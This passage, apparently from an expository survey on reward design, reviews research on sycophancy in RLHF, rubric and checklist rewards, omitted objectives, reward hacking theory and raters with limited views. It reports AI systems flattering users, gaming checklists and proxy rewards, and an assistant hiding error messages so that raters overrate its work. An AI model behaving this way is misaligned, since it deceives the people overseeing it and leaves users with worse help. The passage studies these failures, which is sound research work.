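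When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose for every model, including by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The experiment used synthetic profiles and deliberately difficult messages, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

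### Do raters prefer agreement?

The human preference for agreeable replies varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large ones by having a model grade how far each reply agreed with the user. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement had matched people's in about 92% of test cases. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with true claims.

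The exceptions are more worrying. When the user made a wrong claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually judge replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they rate a reply thumbs up or down, so the result fits the idea that people are poor judges of replies that take their side. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and the researchers trained no models on them, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

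### Principles for a grader

If approval is unreliable, developers can go back to writing down what they want, this time in ordinary language. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and it already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out. OpenAI said afterwards that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests, and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good.

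Developers can also use written principles directly in training by having a model apply them. Anthropic did this in 2022 with a method it called Constitutional AI. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, the constitution. A language model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies, and then to compare pairs of replies. Those comparisons trained a reward model in the usual way. People still decided what counted as good behaviour by writing the principles, but a model did the labelling that human raters would otherwise have done.

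A principle such as "be honest but kind" would be useless as a term in a crowd robot's reward, because no sensor measures it. A language model can roughly apply the principle because it was trained on a lot of text in which people are honest or kind, though how well it does so depends on the model.

### A rubric for one question

General principles give a grader little help with a particular question, so researchers have started to write a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics, with a reference answer to guide them. Each item had a label, and each label was worth a fixed number of points: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The simplest way to turn a rubric into a reward is

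$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if a grading model decides that the reply satisfies it and 0 if not.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The rubric has seven items. One imperfect reply might work out the 780 mEq carefully, call the condition severe and recommend the full dose. Another might say only to give about 150 mEq, because a rapid full correction is dangerous.

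| Item | Points | Full dose, worked out | Safe dose, briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | 0 or 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | 0 or 0.3 | 0 |
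| Doesn't leave out the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total out of 5.3 | | 1.7 to 2.7 | 2.6 |

The full-dose reply meets half of each of two items, so graders could mark those items either way. A strict grader gives it a reward of 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the safe reply. A lenient grader gives it 0.51, so a reply that recommends five times the right dose scores higher than one that recommends the right dose. A complete answer gets 1.0, so training would eventually favour it, but until the model can produce complete answers, it matters how the partial ones rank.

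Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. A competent grader can then weigh a dangerous dose more heavily than neat arithmetic. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, which the researchers call brittle, though the sum is easier to inspect.

### What the rubrics added

The researchers measured the effect by training a seven-billion-parameter model on various rewards and scoring it on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

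| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The rubrics helped, and a good part of the benefit came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers. A fixed list of generic items, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. HealthBench marks replies with rubrics, which favours a model that has trained on them. However, rubric training also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test, which has no rubric, by up to 7% relative to training on the grader's mark alone.

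These experiments compare rubrics with other marks from a language model, so they don't show whether rubrics beat rewards learned from preferences. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made that comparison. They started from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one collection of prompts from real users. The model wrote two replies to each prompt, a scoring method picked the better one, and direct preference optimisation trained the model on the most clearly separated pairs. Between the runs shown here, the researchers changed the scoring method:

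- Skywork and ArmoRM, two existing reward models.
- A much larger language model that marked each reply out of 100.
- The same larger model with a checklist for each prompt, helped by small programs for items that code can check.

| Test | Before tuning | Skywork | ArmoRM | Grader alone | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
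| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists improved the model on every test, though on strict IFEval by just 0.1. The paper's title claims more than this. IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench check whether a reply obeys explicit constraints, which is what a checklist contains. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which judge general quality on ordinary requests, the Skywork reward model did better than the checklists, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The checklists also had help from a larger model, and Skywork and ArmoRM had not been trained on these prompts.

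The cleanest comparison is between the last two columns, because the same grader did the marking in both. Adding checklists improved all five scores. The programs explain some of this, but on FollowBench the checklists scored 73.8 even without them, against 70.3 for the grader alone. One of the paper's examples suggests why. Asked to mark translations of a greeting into Spanish, the grader without a checklist gave 100 to a correct translation and also to a garbled string in several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the garbled string zero. (The program that was supposed to check for Spanish had given it 100 as well.)

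### When the rubric asks for flattery

Any mistake in a rubric also carries over into the grades. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values that sound desirable, including supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these values because graders applying them tended to favour sycophantic replies. The prompt for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

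The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and on a counterpart that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and their counterparts 36.9%. The gap was small, but it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went both ways, so only some rubrics carry this danger.

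The training algorithm may help to explain the growth. It is called GRPO, and Gunjal and colleagues used it too. It generates a group of replies to each prompt and adjusts the policy according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

which measures how far reply $i$ scored above or below the rest of its group. If four replies score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last has a value of about 1.73. If they score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last also has a value of 1.73. When the replies are otherwise equally good, a grader's slight liking for agreement can therefore influence training as strongly as a large difference in quality.

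### Answers a program can check

Training on mathematics and programming often needs neither raters nor rubrics. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, how useful it is depends on having a correct answer to check against, so it also suits tasks such as reading text in images or counting objects.

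Gunjal and colleagues treat this as a rubric with a single item, and the formula does reduce to that, but the practical difference is large. Whether an answer equals 42 doesn't depend on the grader, so the policy can't exploit a grader's preference for confident prose. However, the reward covers only the answer, and a student who asks for help with a proof may get the right result through a faulty argument or in a discouraging tone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds items penalising faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, and other work in which checked answers and rubrics together did better than either alone. The bakery question has no answer to check, so a program could at most count the suggested names.

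### Who does the judging?

Rubrics are arguably an advance in enumeration. A rubric for the bicarbonate question has to cover only one patient, whereas a reward for a station hall had to cover every pedestrian who might cross it. Fixing the case removes most of the exceptions, so seven items may be nearly enough. The poor results of generic rubrics support this view, as does a test in which Gunjal and colleagues had grader models of different sizes pick the better of two medical answers. A rubric made every grader more accurate and helped the smaller ones most, so it must have supplied something they lacked.

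The other view is that rubrics only move the hard part to the models that write and apply them. Some items, such as whether a text flows logically or contains anything irrelevant, name a quality and leave the grader to recognise it. In the medical experiments, a single overall mark from the grader worked better than adding up the scores for each item. Removing the labels that rank the items by importance didn't lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. If the designers' weights contribute so little, the grader must be deciding how much each item counts.

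A fix that Viswanathan and colleagues had to make supports the same view. In early runs, the model learned to satisfy checklists by describing the reply it would give instead of giving it. To stop this, they added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and match its context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". Deciding whether a reply meets that requirement takes good judgement.

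Each view is right about some rubric items. Someone can list a recommendation of about 150 mEq in advance, and almost any grader can check it. An item about matching the context names a hard-to-enumerate behaviour without spelling out what it involves. The evidence for rubrics is strongest in medicine, science and explicit instructions, where graders can check much of what makes a reply good. A rubric for the baker could require some names and a mention of the rent, but the grader would still have to judge whether the mention was tactful, and graders can also favour flattery.

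The checklists also worked better when the model writing them had seen some failures. Viswanathan and colleagues generated replies of varying quality, then had a model list the ways they could fail. Training on these lists gave better results on most tests than training on lists drawn from the prompt alone. Shiba and colleagues had arrived at their 8 m lane change in much the same way.

### What the laboratories say they use

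Leading laboratories say they use a mixture of these methods. OpenAI said in 2025 that its reward signals included whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. After the GPT-4o incident, it kept using user feedback but said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when doing so. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that is far longer than the original list of principles. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly it explains the reasons behind its guidance and leaves decisions to the model's judgement. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies.

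For models that write code and use tools, the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify. OpenAI's accounts don't give the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much a user's approval now counts when it conflicts with the written principles.

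## Why the same omissions recur

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts decide whether a robot's crossing of a station hall is acceptable, such as whether the pedestrian is a child, whether she has seen the robot, and whether she has waved it through. These facts can combine in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways, but a weighted sum of them has only twenty weights. A person who judged one combination every four seconds, about the pace at which Christiano's raters compared clips, would need seven weeks without sleep to judge them all.

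Twenty weights are not enough, because how much one fact should count can depend on the others. The robot should wait rather than cut ahead if nobody has waved, but it should go if the walker has stopped and waved, because waiting would leave both of them standing there. In a weighted sum, the difference between crossing and waiting is the weight on crossing, which is the same in both situations. That weight would have to be negative in the first situation and positive in the second, so no choice of weights works.

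The designer can add a term for crossing after a wave, but twenty facts form 190 pairs, and some combinations of three also matter. For example, a running child who waves has probably not agreed to let the robot through. There are 1,140 combinations of three, and a formula with a term for every possible combination would need 1,048,576 weights, one for each situation.

Most of these situations never occur, and many that do need no special treatment, so a short formula can be right nearly everywhere that matters. The number of possible situations shows only that the formula must be wrong somewhere if the facts interact in ways it has no term for. The crowd robot is the clearest case, because many of its exceptions depend on what someone else believes or has signalled. A backflip has far fewer exceptions, which helped Kim and colleagues write a reward for it.

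### What the formula omits can pay for what it includes

Protecting something that the formula omits does not raise an optimiser's score, and using it up often does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values. The person wants more of each, but resources are too limited to raise them all at once. The person gives a robot a formula that covers only some of the attributes.

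They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for an attribute in the formula, so it would not have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The formula includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which takes more effort. It leaves out diversity, which also takes effort to measure, and well-being, which is harder still. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

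| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Formula's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The formula works well at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and raising them does more good than harm. Beyond 5 it reduces the true value, and by 7 the whole gain is gone. The last step raises the score by 0.14 but lowers the true value by 1.86.

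The loss stops there because nothing in this example can fall below zero. A second theorem covers worlds where the loss can continue. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, true value eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designer put in the formula. Diminishing returns help create these conditions, since each further unit of revenue is worth less while the diversity it replaces is worth more.

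Real training doesn't optimise this completely. The SARL robot, trained on the standard crowd reward, spent a quarter of its time within 0.3 m of somebody in the densest crowd, which is bad but far from the worst possible. Once a robot has reached its goal, it gains nothing more from other people's discomfort. Still, darting fits the pattern in the model, because the robot saves time partly by making a walker brake.

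Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is a robot that holds every omitted attribute constant. It could safely improve the others, but somebody would have to tell it what to hold constant. The second is for the person to keep revising the formula. If the robot might waste any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe plan is to switch it off immediately. But if it never wastes resources, the person can guarantee small improvements by always listing the attributes that matter most at the time. In the example, she would switch the robot off when all four attributes reached 5, because true value is then at its highest and any new formula that left something out would lower it.

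The human must know which attributes matter most, and the robot must not change the world faster than the human can respond. The result fits what Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, where collecting all the comparisons at the start of training made the policy worse.

### Tasks that no score per moment can express

Reward functions usually score each moment by what is happening then, regardless of what came before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be expressed this way. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths, and for each definition they find tasks that no such reward captures. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

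A robot in a corridor can face a similar task. Suppose it meets two people in turn and goes back to the middle of the corridor in between. It may pass both on the left or both on the right, but it shouldn't weave. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for passing the first person on the left and right, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards for the second. Then

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L).$$

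The acceptable routes are on the left of the equation and the weaving ones are on the right. If both acceptable routes scored higher than both weaving ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the best ones under some reward. There must be a list of permitted actions for each state, and the set must contain every policy that chooses from those lists. In the corridor, the lists would have to permit both sides each time, which would also permit weaving.

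The usual fix is to include some history in the state. If the robot's state records which side it used last, the reward can penalise switching sides. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing the state resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Two of the robot cases show why history matters in practice. *HALO*'s robot turned back into obstacles that had left the camera's view, and *LAPP*'s completed only a small part of its backflip when the reward model could use only the present moment.

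Adding history makes the counting problem worse, though. A record of ten moves in four directions has $4^{10}$ possible values, which is 1,048,576 again. Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards over whole histories, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. Adding history also doesn't prevent omissions, since a robot can record everything that happened in the hall while its reward leaves out most of it.

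The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a reward expressing a task in a given finite environment, or reports that none exists. But when the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs that set as its input, and nobody can supply it for a hard-to-enumerate behaviour.

The designer must also know where the robot will work. A reward may exist for a task in each of several environments, even though no single reward works in all of them. This somewhat supports the suspicion that one set of numbers won't suit both a rush-hour crowd and a hospital corridor.

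Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, in tiny worlds that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The problem also occurs outside specially built examples, then, although random tasks may not resemble the ones people want robots to do.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

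A proxy can be incomplete and still harmless, provided that raising it never lowers what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their definition on this. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the other. In symbols, with $J$ for a policy's expected total reward,

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

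One of their examples is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is harmless when the omitted items together matter no more than any single item the proxy includes.

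Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. When all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The same holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones. A useful simplification may still be possible when the set of policies is finite, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant.

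This standard may be too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy can fail it because of a policy that does great good but scores badly, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. In the cleaning example, too, neglecting the kitchen raises the robot's proxy score only if its time is limited, which is the kind of constraint Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly every imperfect proxy makes some bad trade-off look good, and the resource model explains why optimising the proxy would lead to that trade-off.

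*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if optimising it leads to less true reward than that policy earns. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, its true reward averages 1.5. Any robot that maximises the two-room proxy earns at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable by this standard.

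*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition and proves, under its assumptions, that rewards repaired with feedback are not hackable. This result is more encouraging than the 2022 theorem, but it guarantees only that the new policy does no worse than the reference policy. If the reference robot darts, a new robot that darts just as often still meets the standard.

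### Failures that arrive suddenly

How badly a faulty reward turns out also depends on how capable the optimiser is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained policies of different sizes on them. They sort the faults into three kinds, all of which also appear among the earlier cases:

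- The formula gives the right quantity the wrong weight, as the CARLA driving reward did with its tiny penalty for wrecking the car.
- It uses a different quantity for the same idea, as ROUGE counts shared words in place of accuracy.
- It measures the right quantity in too few places, as the crowd reward stops measuring closeness at 0.2 m.

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and a policy controls some of them. The designers want short journeys, but the formula rewards a high average speed. Small policy networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. With invented numbers, ten cars might average 25 m/s when they all merge. If nine drive at 30 m/s and one stays stopped, the average rises to 27 m/s, but the tenth car never finishes its journey.

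Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a lower true reward as policies became more capable. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a different kind of behaviour, like the parked car. Besides larger networks, the causes included more training in the Atari game and finer control of the cars in the traffic simulation.

A sudden change is hard to foresee by testing smaller models, and the usual warning signs didn't help much. The proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated in most cases of hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

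Pan and colleagues wrote the faulty rewards themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The other four did no such harm, and in one of the Atari tasks larger networks usually did better on the true score as well. The insulin result also depends on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they score the task by the cost to a patient with little money, but a richer patient might prefer it.

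One response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The KL penalty used for language models serves a similar purpose.

### Treating the formula as evidence

A robot could also take its formula less literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. They assume she chose it because it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights she wrote and $w$ for the weights she really wants, then

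$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}.$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ lists the feature totals (steps on grass, for instance) expected from a robot following $\tilde{w}$ in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights she might want from the weights she wrote.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. Lava therefore adds nothing to the reward in her tests, whatever its weight, so her choice of reward is equally consistent with any weight on lava. A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless because the formula doesn't penalise it, but a robot that considers where Alice tested the reward concludes that it doesn't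 know what she thinks of lava.

The robot then chooses the route with the best worst-case score. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and considers weights of 2, 0 and −10 for each square of lava. A six-step route over two squares of lava would score −2, −6 or −26, respectively. A ten-step route around the lava scores −10 whatever the weight. The literal robot uses a weight of 0 and takes the short route for −6, while the cautious robot compares the worst scores, −26 and −10, and goes around.

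In simulation, this method kept robots out of lava much better than following the formula literally, even when the robots had no lava sensor and worked from raw observations. It did worse when a classifier that had never seen lava first labelled the terrain as dirt, grass or target. The method also requires the true reward to be among those the robot considers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums.

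A crowd robot whose designer had tested it only among commuters could use this reasoning to slow down for a running child, which might prevent a dangerous sudden movement. But nearly everything in a station hall is new in some respect, and a robot that always expects the worst may stop moving altogether. The paper acknowledges that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggests asking the designer follow-up questions about whatever the robot is unsure of.

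### What comparisons repair

With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to list features and their interactions, because the network can learn both. But the FAPL crowd robot was trained on 1,500 comparisons, and judging every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts separately would take over a million judgements. The network fills the gap by treating similar situations alike. This often works, since people's judgements aren't arbitrary. It is riskier with a wave, which changes only a few pixels of the picture but reverses the right answer.

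They help less with tasks that depend on history. A rater who watches a whole clip can easily prefer a robot that keeps to one side over one that weaves. But a reward model that adds up a score for each moment, as in the 2017 experiments, can't learn that preference unless its input includes the recent past. The equation for the corridor applies to both learned and hand-written rewards.

Learning a reward from comparisons does not make it safe to optimise without limit. Skalse and colleagues think learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before releasing it.

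If raters see everything, choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and share a single reward function, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every path up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this earlier result and ask what happens when raters can't see everything.

### What raters can't see

Suppose an assistant installs a graphics driver, which works and is worth 1 point, and then tries to install another program, which fails and costs 5. The true total is −4. If the error message appears on screen, the rater gives it −4. But the assistant can also send error messages to a place where the rater won't see them. The rater then sees a clean log and has to guess. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it never tried the second installation and a 20% chance that it failed unseen, her estimate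 is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0.$$

The hidden failure now looks 4 points better than the visible one, so by the Bradley–Terry formula she will prefer it about 98% of the time. More suspicion shrinks the gap, but the gap disappears only if she is certain that a clean log conceals a failure. Hiding errors also makes reckless attempts worthwhile, because a success gets full credit and a failure looks the same as not having tried.

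Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error as the amount by which raters overrate it, which is 4 in this example. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error than a reference policy and looks better to raters. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Another fault is overjustification, where a policy sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. They prove that if what happened fully determines raters' partial view of it, then any policy that looks best to raters but isn't the best must have at least one of these faults.

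In the clearest of the earlier examples, a simulated hand only seemed to grasp its object. The researchers noticed, but such errors are harder to spot when an assistant reads web pages or runs programs its users never see. Trainers can correct for some of this if they know what raters believe when they see each log. Lang and colleagues show that even then, the feedback sometimes determines the true reward but sometimes leaves so much doubt that the resulting policy could be very bad.

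### Whose judgements count

Raters also disagree. If 70 out of 100 prefer a brisk delivery robot to a slow one, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the brisk robot about 0.85 higher, a gap that reflects the size of the majority. A policy trained only to maximise that reward will still be brisk every time, just as it would if all 100 had agreed.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, separate what raters share from what they don't. In their model, each rater's reward is the sum of a personal part and a large penalty $K$ for anything unsafe, which is the same for everyone. They prove that if

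$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a path and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal part, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks every safe path above every unsafe one. For example, if personal taste is worth at most 1 point per step, it can add or subtract at most 35 points over 35 steps. Two paths can then differ by at most 70 points on taste, so any penalty above 70 settles the matter.

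This is reassuring about collisions, which nearly everyone regards as much worse than a slow trip, but less reassuring about darting. The participants in the atrium study by Lo and colleagues behaved very differently when they met the robot, and they may well have disagreed about which crossings were rude. Such disagreement belongs in the personal part, where a group that supplies most of the data can dominate.

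A second theorem describes when one group's ranking takes over completely. Suppose people have compared $n$ paths, and let $m$ be the smallest number of paths that the group ranks between any two on which people disagree. The learned ranking matches the group's exactly if its share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{n-1}{m+n}.$$

This threshold is higher than it looks. If people disagree about any pair, they also disagree about some pair of neighbours in the group's ranking, which makes $m$ zero. With 100 paths, the group would have to supply more than 99% of the data.

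The theorem therefore guarantees a complete takeover only in extreme cases, but a group can distort the ranking in much less extreme ones. Lin and Brown trained a reward model on simulated raters, most of whom shared one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overrated whatever the majority liked. When they added this reward to the reward for a new task, the results were sensitive to its weight and suffered from the imbalance.

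Their own method avoids adding rewards together. It learns a range of skills from the comparisons and trains a second policy to combine them for the new task. They report that, without any written safety reward, the method had far fewer safety violations and performed the task about as well as methods given the true safety costs. The tests were simulations that assumed shared safety rules, so they don't show how the method would work where people disagree about what is safe.

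### How people choose

Training on comparisons also depends on an assumption about how people choose between clips. Usually, the assumption is that a rater adds up the rewards in each clip. Lin and Brown also describe an alternative, in which raters judge how close each action was to the best one available. Suppose one clip shows a robot that starts a metre from its goal and dawdles, but arrives. In another, the robot starts far away and steers perfectly, but the clip ends before it gets there. A rater who adds up rewards may prefer the first clip, while one who judges each action will prefer the second.

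This particular mistake may not matter much. According to earlier work that Lin and Brown cite, if raters judge decisions but the reward model assumes they judge results, maximising the learned reward still leads to the same best policy.

Errors in people's judgement are more serious. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't work out both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions. A person who keeps choosing flattering replies may want flattery, or she may want good advice and be bad at recognising it. Her choices alone fit both explanations. The thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update were ambiguous in the same way.
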